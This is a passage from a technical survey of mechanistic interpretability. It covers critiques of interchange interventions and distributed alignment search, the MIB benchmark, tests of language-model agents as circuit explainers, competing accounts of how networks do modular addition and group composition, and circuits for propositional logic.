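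The method is lenient towards hypotheses that are too detailed. Someone who claims that the activation carries a and b separately may swap it only between inputs that agree on both. This is a milder test, which a network that stores only the sum will pass. In the extreme case, if the claim is that the activation carries the entire input, there is nothing to swap. Interchange interventions are stricter here because they also require the output to change as the hypothesis predicts when the variable changes.

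### How many explanations pass

A perfect score would identify the correct explanation if only one explanation could get it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to test nearly every possible explanation. One network had two inputs and two hidden layers of three neurons each, and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one input is 1.

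They first looked for circuits and found 85 subnetworks that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they counted the ways to assign a logic gate to every neuron that fitted its activations, and found an average of 535.8. They then reversed the order, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network where each could be implemented. They found 159 alignments with perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

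In another XOR network from the study, one neuron can be interpreted in several ways. Its activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when one of them is 1, and lowest when both are. If activations above −0.003 count as true, the neuron computes NAND, which is false only when both inputs are 1. If the threshold is 0.321 instead, it computes NOR, which is true only when both inputs are 0.

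If we treat the neuron as having three levels, each reading ignores a distinction between two of them, and allowing three-valued variables could merge some of the explanations. The different circuits would remain, and some may be equally correct, as when two components copy the same input in the OR-gate example.

A high IIA is evidence against most of the alternative algorithms, though it doesn't single out one. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR, and only four had a perfect alignment with the network that has the NAND and NOR readings.

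The number of explanations grew quickly with the width of the hidden layers:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Median number, starting from circuits | Median number, starting from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

The circuit counts are underestimates because the researchers had to skip the largest circuits. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

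Training on more tasks, by contrast, reduced the number of explanations per task, probably because the network had less spare capacity. In a network with three neurons per layer that computed several logic gates at once, the reduction was statistically significant up to four gates, but not beyond. A language model is far wider than these networks but also has far more to learn, so the results don't show whether it would have more or fewer explanations per task. Greater size doesn't seem to be enough to narrow them down. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits.

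### When the map does the work

DAS permits only rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for a task then has a perfect alignment with every network that meets five conditions:

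- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is endless, as strings of text do.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input exactly.
- In every layer, each possible output has some hidden state that leads to it.
- The algorithm's steps can fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random weights almost certainly meets the second. The third can fail in theory, but in practice language models seem able to produce nearly every output.

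The addition example shows why the result holds. Suppose a network adds three numbers by some unknown route. Because the hidden state identifies the input, a flexible map can look up a and b, add them, and write their sum, 5, in a coordinate labelled S. When the researcher changes S to 7, the map must convert the altered coordinates back into a hidden state, and it can produce one from which the later layers output 11. IIA is then perfect, even though the map did the addition that gave S its value.

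Sutter and colleagues then trained flexible maps to see whether this happens in practice. On the task with four objects, rotations worked well in the first layer and much worse in the third, which suggests that the equalities are available early and then disappear. With flexible maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the results no longer gave evidence about the order of the steps. Flexible maps also reached more than 80% IIA on a network with random weights.

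They also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm's one variable recorded whether the repeated name came first or second. Only models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task, yet the algorithm aligned perfectly with models of every size when their weights were random, so the theorem's fifth condition is not always needed.

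A proof that a map exists doesn't guarantee that training will find it, or that it will work on new inputs. Flexible maps stayed near chance for the algorithm that stores the first of the four objects, apparently because they were too small. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map for the Pythia task on one set of names and tested it on another, IIA was low because the map had learned facts about particular names rather than a general way to read the variable.

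### Dormant pathways

Even a single direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the example of a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x), y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

Only h₃ carries the signal. The unit h₁ varies with the input but does not affect the output. The unit h₂ could affect the output but is always 0, so it is dormant.

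With a base of x = 1 and a source of x = 5, patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is the source's answer. The patch produces this answer by using the variation in h₁ to switch on h₂, which the network never otherwise uses, so the matching output can wrongly suggest that the patch found where x is stored.

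MLP blocks have many dimensions in which this can happen. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes a vector of only 768 numbers, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for the position of the repeated name in the MLP block of layer 8, which the 2022 circuit study had found unimportant. They compared the result with a direction in the residual stream just after that layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and the wrong name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average, which is the aim of the patch.

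| What they patched | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction from DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ineffective part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole block or stream | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that should not matter eliminates most of the direction's effect, and patching the whole block has a small effect opposite to the expected one. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. The residual stream is also a safer place to look, because everything earlier components contribute at that position has to pass through it.

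Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact works in layers that don't seem to store it. Makelov and colleagues think that dormant pathways also explain this result. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated many such edits by intervening on one direction in an MLP block. Removing the ineffective part of that direction removed nearly all of the edit's effect.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, view these results as facts about how a network's activations are arranged, not as illusions. They also argue that the check rejects good directions as well as bad ones. In the toy network, removing the ineffective part of h₃ leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector gives 1.8 when it should give 5.

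This counterexample depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. Makelov and colleagues' code rescales it to length 1, and the patch then gives exactly 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after rescaling, because only one direction in that hidden layer affects the output, so the toy network is too simple to show whether the check works.

Wu and colleagues have a better argument about the size of the effect. The MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they read as a failure to find anything. The logit difference can shrink a lot without changing the answer. For example, it falls by about 50% when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components usually share a signal, so one component that removes half of the difference is important, and three of them would change the answer. But a dormant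 component doesn't share the signal in an ordinary run, so this reply supports using the logit difference as a measure more than it supports DAS.

Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to make the model return the source's answer for that pair, and it would probably fail on other facts.

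Both teams found the position signal in the residual stream after layer 8, with an IIA of 70% to 75%. Wu and colleagues then traced how it gets there. IIA was about 11% before the layer, 48% in the output of its attention heads, and 69% after the layer. No single head in the layer scored above zero, and the two that the 2022 study had named scored less than 20% together. The signal therefore seems to depend on many heads at once, which a ranking of individual heads would not show.

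Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute is mostly about goals. A dormant pathway that works is a success for someone who wants to control the model, but it is the wrong answer for someone who wants to know how the model normally picks a name.

### The case for restricting the map

The simplest way to guard against the map performing the computation itself is to allow only rotations. Some evidence suggests that this helps. As the largest Pythia model learned to identify indirect objects, the IIA of rotations rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on networks with random weights, where it stayed at chance unless the hidden layer was many times larger than the input.

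But the restriction to rotations is an assumption about how networks store information. If a network stores a variable along a curve, a rotation may miss it, and researchers have found concepts that models seem to store in such ways. Sutter and colleagues lean towards rotations but admit they can't justify the preference formally, and they recommend deciding case by case. In their experiments, rotations sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so even a rotation may learn part of the task.

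Testing on new names or sentences is useful for any map, since it exposed the flexible maps that had memorised names, but it doesn't detect dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction still had its misleading effect on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. To detect a dormant pathway, a researcher also has to patch the whole component and check whether the effect remains.

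### A benchmark with two tracks

The MIB benchmark of Mueller and colleagues has separate tracks for finding a circuit, which concerns which components a model needs, and finding a variable, which concerns how they work together. Both tracks use the same four tasks: indirect object identification, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B and include a small one that the researchers trained to have a known circuit.

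In the circuit track, a method has to produce circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. If f(Cₖ) is the faithfulness of the circuit that contains a share k of the edges, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk, for k from 0 to 1.

CPR should be high and CMD close to 0. Averaging over sizes means that a method can't win by choosing one convenient cut-off.

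In the variable track, a method has to provide a location and a way to translate the activations there into features. The benchmark then swaps the features that should stand for a variable and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Mueller and colleagues found that attribution methods and methods that learn which edges to keep were best at finding circuits, while DAS was best at finding variables. Sparse autoencoders, which learn features without information about the algorithm, did no better than plain neurons at finding variables. DAS has an advantage on this test because it is trained on nearly the same objective that the test measures.

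A competition on the benchmark followed in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using non-linear functions in training made substantial gains on the variable track. The work of Sutter and colleagues makes such gains hard to interpret, since a more flexible method may be better at finding a variable or better at creating one. MIB offers some protection against this problem because its private test for indirect objects uses names and objects that are absent from the public data.

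A high score on the variable track is also a limited result, because it covers only one quantity in the algorithm and one place in the network.

### Language-model agents as circuit explainers

Proposals about what a circuit computes still come mostly from people. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents could take over this work. It uses 84 small transformers that other researchers had trained to follow known programs, so the role of each of the 163 components was known. Using these transformers also avoided a problem that Haklay and colleagues had found with famous circuits, which is that an agent may simply remember them.

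The agent receives a circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it records attention patterns and activations, proposes a role, and writes code for an intervention to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, the agent tries again. At the end, it gives each component one of five labels, describes its role in words, and states the task the whole circuit performs. For example, in the circuit that computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", an MLP block marks each "x" and an attention head averages the marks.

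| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of role descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task descriptions | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The labels are the easiest part, because one of them applies to 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would be right 44% of the time. The descriptions are a better measure, and even the best agent scored only 0.59 on them. Two language models graded each description and the lower grade counted, which makes the scores conservative.

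The stronger models usually proposed roles that fit their observations. They went wrong more often when testing those proposals, because they made incomplete plans, wrote code that failed, or left questions unresolved.

Khan and colleagues also tried the agent on a circuit that Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it described 8 of the 10 components correctly, including some that turned out to be redundant. With GPT-5.4, it got 6 right and 3 partly right. Both versions recovered the main route by which the numbers reach the end of the prompt.

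The benchmark measures less of the organisation than its name suggests. The agent writes a short account of how information flows between the components, but Khan and colleagues don't grade it. The circuits also contain fewer than two components on average, so most have little organisation to explain. A harder test would ask the agent for an algorithm and then check its predictions with interchange interventions. For example, it could check whether the Llama circuit outputs 11 when the state for a + b comes from another problem.

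## Rival accounts of how networks add numbers

Two networks can answer every addition problem correctly but add in different ways. Researchers have studied this most closely in small networks that learn addition modulo p, where the count returns to 0 on reaching p. Hours on a clock work like this with p = 12, so 10 + 3 = 1. There are only p² problems, so researchers can test a network on all of them and often fit formulas to the whole computation. They still disagree about how many algorithms these networks learn.

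### Adding by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with p = 113 on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs early on, and only much later in training began to get the other pairs right, a delayed improvement known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the trained network works with angles:

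1. Place each number on a circle. The number a becomes the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency.
2. Add the two angles, using the identities
cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb),
sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is right.

On a clock face with k = 1, each hour is 30 degrees. For 10 + 3, 10 becomes (0.50, −0.87) and 3 becomes (0, 1). The identities give 0.50 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 for the cosine and −0.87 × 0 + 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 for the sine. These are the coordinates of 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock.

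The correct answer, 1, then scores 1, but its neighbours 0 and 2 both score 0.87. Adding a second frequency, k = 5, widens the gap to a total of 2 for the correct answer against 1 for the best wrong answer. The network in the study used five frequencies.

A weighted sum of five cosines, each with a different frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's logits. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits raised the network's error sharply, while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, sines and cosines of a single frequency accounted for at least 85% of the variation in activity. Replacing those neurons with the fitted formulas raised the error by only 3%.

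This is strong evidence that the MLP neurons contain the cosine and sine of the summed angle, and that the network computes its answer from them. It is weaker evidence about step 2, because a network can compute these values without multiplying sines and cosines as in the identities.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called the rotation algorithm the clock and described a rival, the pizza. A pizza network averages the two points on the circle and then doubles the angle of the result. For 10 + 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling gives 30 degrees, which is again 1 o'clock.

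Clock networks have to multiply, which attention can do because the attention weights, which depend on the input, multiply the values a head copies. Pizza networks need only addition and absolute values. They can double an angle t because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value between them. (A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive, and otherwise 0.)

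Averaging has a cost. The further apart the two points are on the circle, the closer their average lies to the centre, and the weaker the signal. The two algorithms therefore give different scores:

clock: cos(w(a+b−c))
pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

| Problem on a clock face | Right answer's score, clock | Right answer's score, pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
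| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the last row the two points are opposite, so their average is the centre of the circle and carries no information about the answer. A pizza network needs other frequencies, at which the points for the same two numbers are not opposite.

Zhong and colleagues trained networks with p = 59 and compared an ordinary transformer with one whose attention was constant. They used two measurements to tell the algorithms apart. One of these, gradient symmetry, measures how similar the effects of nudging the vector for a and nudging the vector for b are. A pizza network uses only the sum of the vectors, so the two effects are the same, but they generally differ in a clock network, where the effect of changing a depends on b.

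Distance irrelevance measures whether the correct answer's logit depends on the difference between a and b. It is the average standard deviation of that logit within each group of pairs that share the same difference, divided by its standard deviation over all pairs. If the difference completely determines the logit, the metric is 0.

| | Constant attention | Ordinary attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetry | 0.99 | 0.33 |
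| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |

The constant-attention network therefore seems to use the pizza algorithm, and the ordinary one the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues also kept one circle at a time in the constant-attention network and tried to predict its logits with each algorithm's formula. The pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation. The clock formula still accounted for 75%, so a formula can fit most of a network's output even when it describes the wrong algorithm.

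They then trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention, and found a sharp change from pizza to clock as attention increased. In wider networks, the change came at a higher level of attention. Some networks seemed to use a clock at some frequencies and a pizza at others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that learned the task met the researchers' standard for arranging the numbers in circles, and the comparison between clock and pizza leaves out the rest.

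The pizza account also left one step unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues recorded the MLP block's output on every possible input, which confirmed that the block doubles the angle but didn't show how. The later paper treats the neurons as performing numerical integration, with each neuron contributing one term to a sum that approximates an integral.

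### One abstract algorithm for both

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, several whole numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only the number 10 does both.

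The networks do something similar with less exact sets. Suppose the modulus is 11, the right answer is 0, and two neurons are centred on 0. The first has frequency 1 and raises the scores of 9, 10, 0, 1 and 2. The second has frequency 4, at which numbers three apart are neighbours on the circle, so it raises the scores of 5, 8, 0, 3 and 6, and 0 is the only number whose score both neurons raise.

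McCracken and colleagues prove that a few frequencies are enough for networks that choose frequencies at random and add up their cosines. With a modulus of 59, four frequencies give at least an even chance that the right answer will score more than 0.4 above every other. With a modulus of 5,900, eight are enough. In trained clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.

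McCracken and colleagues use "algorithm" to mean a strategy that the whole network carries out, whereas earlier researchers had used the word for what a circuit does at one frequency. They compare it to breadth-first search, which is the same method of exploring a graph whether the programmer stores the waiting items in a queue or a linked list. In this sense, the two versions of the multiplying device also share an algorithm, "multiply by one factor, then by the other", although they put different numbers on the middle wire. Researchers still need to know which version they have to predict what an intervention on that wire will do.

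An abstraction this broad could be true by definition. The proof that neurons respond to sets of this kind works for any neuron whose activity follows a sine wave, as McCracken and colleagues acknowledge. The evidence therefore comes from how well sine waves fit the neurons and how few frequencies the networks use. McCracken and colleagues replaced neurons with fitted waves in many MLPs and transformers and kept 100% accuracy, though neurons in the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves. The account excludes networks with one hidden layer and a separate input unit for each number, which learn every possible frequency (about half as many as the modulus). McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or learned number vectors reduces the number of frequencies to a handful.

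### Whether clocks exist

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, much the same team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) later made the stronger claim that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". They grouped neurons by frequency and examined the shape each group's inputs trace over all pairs of numbers. If each neuron responds to a and b with the same phase (the point on the circle where its response peaks), the group's inputs form a filled disc, as they would if the network added the points for a and b. If the two phases are unrelated, the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. A true clock would produce a circle.

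Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded the clock and pizza networks published by Zhong and colleagues and found that the neurons in both had disc-shaped inputs, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variation in each case. Across hundreds of new networks, the phases had nearly the same distribution in those with ordinary attention as in those with constant attention. Only networks that received the two number vectors side by side, rather than added or averaged, learned the torus. Because a disc is a flattened torus, they describe all of these networks as using one family of shapes.

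This is good evidence that the attention layer of the supposed clock adds the two points rather than multiplying them. But the published clock and pizza networks behave differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy dropped to zero at certain differences between a and b, while the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. They also differ greatly in gradient symmetry. Similar shapes at one layer don't explain these results, so it seems premature to say the networks perform the same steps.

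The coordinates researchers use can also make one algorithm look like two. Earlier work had suggested that networks multiply modulo p in a less orderly way than they add, because their number vectors seemed to use every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to arranging the numbers in their usual order. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 has an exponent. The exponents of 2 and 6 are 2 and 3, which add to 5, so the product of 2 and 6 is the fifth power of 3, which is 5. A transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 multiplies by adding exponents in this way, and it uses only a few frequencies when the numbers are arranged by exponent.

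### Shuffling five cards

A similar dispute arose over group composition, a more general task. A group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The network receives two shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both. Addition modulo p is also group composition, with each operation moving a fixed number of steps around a circle.

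Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed an algorithm from representation theory, which studies groups by assigning each operation g a matrix ρ(g). The matrices multiply in the same way that the operations combine. According to their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them to get ρ(ab), and gives each answer c the score

tr(ρ(ab) ρ(c⁻¹)),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix and c⁻¹ is the operation that undoes c. When c is right, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the score is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the rotation algorithm is a special case.

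Several results seemed to support this. In the main network, two representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the logits: the four-dimensional "standard" representation and the "sign" representation, which records only whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps. Nearly all of the network's vectors for the input shuffles lay within these two, and 126 of its 128 neurons each belonged to just one of them. Removing the part of the neurons' activity that matched the standard ρ(ab) raised the error from almost zero to a level worse than guessing, whereas removing the parts that matched ρ(a) and ρ(b) separately made no difference. Chughtai and colleagues found the same pattern in MLPs and transformers on seven groups.

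In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. A coset is a set of operations that share some property, such as all the shuffles that move the card in place 5 to place 2. For almost every neuron, the input from each shuffle took one of only a few distinct values, one for each coset.

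Suppose a neuron helps determine whether two shuffles together move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first shuffle moves that card to some place i, and the second moves the card in some place j to place 1, so the answer is yes if i = j. The neuron receives a number for j, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, minus the number for i. It is silent when the difference is 0, which means the places match, but also when the difference is negative, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed. If both are silent, the places match. The answers for all 25 combinations of starting and final place together identify the combined shuffle.

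Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits this account equally well. A table of which card goes where is a matrix, and removing its constant part leaves the standard representation. A network that only tracks cards will therefore appear to use that representation throughout, and removing the corresponding part of its activity will make its answers wrong. Finding ρ(ab) in the neurons shows that they contain information about the combined shuffle, but it doesn't show that the network multiplied two matrices to get it.

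### An explanation as a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both accounts had missed. For five cards, the network learns five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and every shuffle rearranges them. Call the set of vectors B. The main circuit gives an answer c the score

−Σ bᵀρ(c)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(a)v − vᵀρ(b̂)b′],

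where a and b̂ are the two input shuffles, v is a fixed vector, and the sum runs over every pair b, b′ from B. The bracket works like the neuron in the coset account. The vector v assigns a number to each of the five vectors, and the bracket is 0 when the two shuffles lead to the same one. The factor before it, bᵀρ(c)b′, comes from the representation matrix for the answer. When a neuron detects a mismatch, this factor lowers the scores of the answers that would have required a match. Each earlier account had therefore described part of the circuit.

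To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that takes the network's weights and proves a lower limit on its accuracy. The program builds an idealised network from the explanation, then calculates how far the real one could depart from it. If the explanation is wrong, the limit still holds, but it may be too low to be useful. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so the proof counts in the explanation's favour only if it is faster than that.

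The proof ran three times as fast as testing every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. Such a proof is a harder test of an explanation than removing parts and measuring the damage, because every unexplained deviation lowers the guarantee. The other 55% of networks may work differently, or they may work the same way but with too much noise for the proof.

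### Addition in language models

Language models add ordinary numbers, so they must also get the size of the answer right. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) used causal interventions to find arithmetic circuits in several models, including Llama 3 8B, and then examined individual MLP neurons. A small share of the neurons accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance, and each seemed to follow a narrow rule, such as making certain answers more likely when one of the numbers falls in a particular range. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that an unordered "bag of heuristics" explains most, but not all, of the models' accuracy.

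Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models of similar size, including Llama 3.1 8B, and gave a more orderly account. They found that the models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for its size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. When they replaced activations with values from a fitted helix, the models kept much of their ability to add. They proposed that the models combine the helices for a and b into one for a + b, as in the clock algorithm. But they didn't establish exactly how the models do this, and the clock and pizza algorithms differ in that step.

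*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published by researchers at Anthropic in 2025, also includes attribution graphs of addition. The graphs showed two parallel paths when Claude 3.5 Haiku calculated 36 + 59. One path approximated the sum, and the other computed its last digit, 5, from 6 + 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, so its description was not a reliable guide to the computation.

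More recent work suggests that a model can use the same circles for several tasks. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes a study by Feucht and colleagues (2026), who found that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays and 24-hour times, made up of circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. It is a single mechanism only in a loose sense, because it divides into parallel computations that each leave the answer ambiguous until they are combined.

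### Whether the accounts conflict

Several of these accounts could describe the same computation. Suppose a model represents the answer to 36 + 59 on two circles, one with a period of 100 and one with a period of 10, and that noise can shift each angle by up to 10 degrees. That shift is almost 3 units on the first circle, so the answer could be anything from 93 to 97, but it is less than a third of a unit on the second, so the last digit must be 5. An attribution graph of this model might well show one path for the approximate answer and another for the last digit.

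Single neurons in the same model could look like heuristics. If s is the sum, a neuron that computes

ReLU[cos(2π(s − 5)/10) − 0.9]

is active only when s ends in 5. Someone who examined this neuron alone would call it a rule about last digits, while someone who examined ten such neurons, one for each digit, could find a circle. Beckmann and Queloz add that a single model may contain both general mechanisms and shallow heuristics, so evidence for one doesn't exclude the other.

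The accounts disagree about how orderly the computation is. A collection of unrelated heuristics could work well for some last digits and badly for others, and it has no intermediate step at which the model represents the whole sum. If the model uses a helix, changing one of its circles should have the same kind of effect for every number. An interchange intervention could test this by copying the circles with periods of 2, 5 and 10 from a run on 21 + 32 = 53 into a run on 36 + 59 = 95. The answer should stay near 95 but end in 3, giving 93. Copying the long circle and the straight line instead should give a number near 53 that ends in 5, namely 55.

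Even if both predictions held, we wouldn't know how the model combined its two inputs, but the results from small networks suggest a test. On a circle with a period of 10, last digits that differ by 5, such as 7 and 2, are exactly opposite each other. If the model averages the two points, as in the Pizza algorithm, the signal from that circle should vanish for 47 + 32 and be almost at full strength for 47 + 36. If it adds the angles, as in the Clock algorithm, the signal should be equally strong for both sums.

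## How four language models work through propositional logic

Propositional logic combines statements that are either true or false, using words such as "and", "or", "not" and "implies". Most circuit studies of how language models work through it have produced a list of attention heads. A 2026 study based on a set of prompts called PropLogic-MI aimed instead to find out how four models organise the work. An earlier circuit study had already gone somewhat beyond listing heads.

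### Four families of heads

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *A Implies B*, gave models short logic problems with two rules. In one example, the rules are that P or Q implies R and that S implies T. P and S are true, Q is false, and the model is asked whether R is true. The prompt begins with several solved problems, which teach the model to answer with a short proof that starts with the fact it depends on. The first letter of the answer should be P here, or S if the question is about T instead.

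Hong and colleagues patched activations between these two versions and measured how the logits of the two letters changed. The heads that mattered fell into four families. The table describes a typical head of each kind in Gemma 2 9B.

| Family | Position it writes to | Where it attends |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | The variable in the question | Over 85% on the conclusion of the right rule |
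| Rule-moving | The end of the prompt | About 50% on the variable in the question |
| Fact-processing | The end of the prompt | About 60% on the relevant fact |
| Decision | The end of the prompt | About 80% on the letter that answers |

Attention weights alone are weak evidence for these roles, so the researchers also patched each head's queries, keys and values separately. For the rule-moving head, only patching the values made a large difference. It attends to the same place whatever the question is, but the content it copies from there changes. The rule-locating head depends on its query, because the question determines which rule it should attend to. The researchers also swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer the same, and patched only the keys at the rules. Patching the rule-locating heads had the largest effect, as expected from their proposed role.

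To test whether the families were sufficient, the researchers let 13 heads run normally in Gemma 2 9B and fixed every other head at its activation from the other question. They did the same with a similar circuit in Mistral 7B. The table gives the resulting logit difference as a fraction of the intact model's. A score of −1 means that the difference is as large as in the intact model but favours the wrong letter.

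| Heads left running | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four families | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except rule-locating | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except rule-moving | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except fact-processing | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except decision | −1.11 | −0.89 |

This already describes how the computation is organised, since it gives an order (find the rule, move it, check the facts, choose the letter) and evidence about what passes between some of the steps. It doesn't explain how the model applies "or". When one fact is true and the other false, the model only has to pick the true fact named in the right rule to solve an "or" problem. If the rule uses "and" instead, it has to pick the false fact, because that fact determines the answer. A model that faces both kinds of problem therefore has to use the connecting word. Hong and colleagues gave both kinds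 only to Gemma 2 27B, and found additional heads in it that attend to "and" and "or" and affect the answer.

The researchers also describe the models as lazy, because the circuit mostly becomes active after the question. The main comparison can't establish this, because the two prompts are identical until the question names a variable. Every earlier activation is therefore identical too, and patching it changes nothing. A separate experiment on Mistral gives some support. When the researchers reversed the truth values of P and Q and patched the fact-processing heads' keys at the facts, the logit difference moved about a third of the way towards the other letter. After the question, those heads seem to read the truth values directly from the facts.

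The MLP blocks ran normally throughout the sufficiency test, as they had in the 2022 study of indirect objects.

### Eleven rules in two orders

The PropLogic-MI prompts are simpler and require no proof. They cover 11 rules of logic, such as the identity law, by which "A and True" has the same value as A. A one-step prompt might be "A is True, B is False, (¬A or ¬B) is", where ¬ means "not". The next word should be "True", because B is false, so ¬B is true. A two-step prompt defines B in terms of A, then has the model evaluate an expression containing B and a third variable, C.

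The researchers tested Qwen3 8B, Qwen3 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 40,000 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair differ in the truth value of one fact. The facts come before the expression in 20,000 pairs and after it in the other 20,000.

For one set of experiments, they divided each prompt into the facts, the expression and the final "is". At each layer, they set the MLP block's output to zero at all the positions in one of these regions, and measured

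R = |(logit difference after ablation − original logit difference) / original logit difference|.

R is 0.75 whether the logit difference falls from 4 to 1 or rises from 4 to 7, so a high value shows that the region matters at that layer but not that it helps.

Ablation at the facts had the most effect in early layers, at the expression in middle layers, and at the final "is" in middle to late layers. Putting the expression before the facts did not reverse the first two stages, so their order does not merely follow the order of the words.

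Zeroing the MLP blocks changed the answer noticeably, but Hong and colleagues had found that patching any block after the first made little difference. The results are compatible because zeroing, unlike patching, removes whatever a block contributes on every prompt.

### Following one fact through the layers

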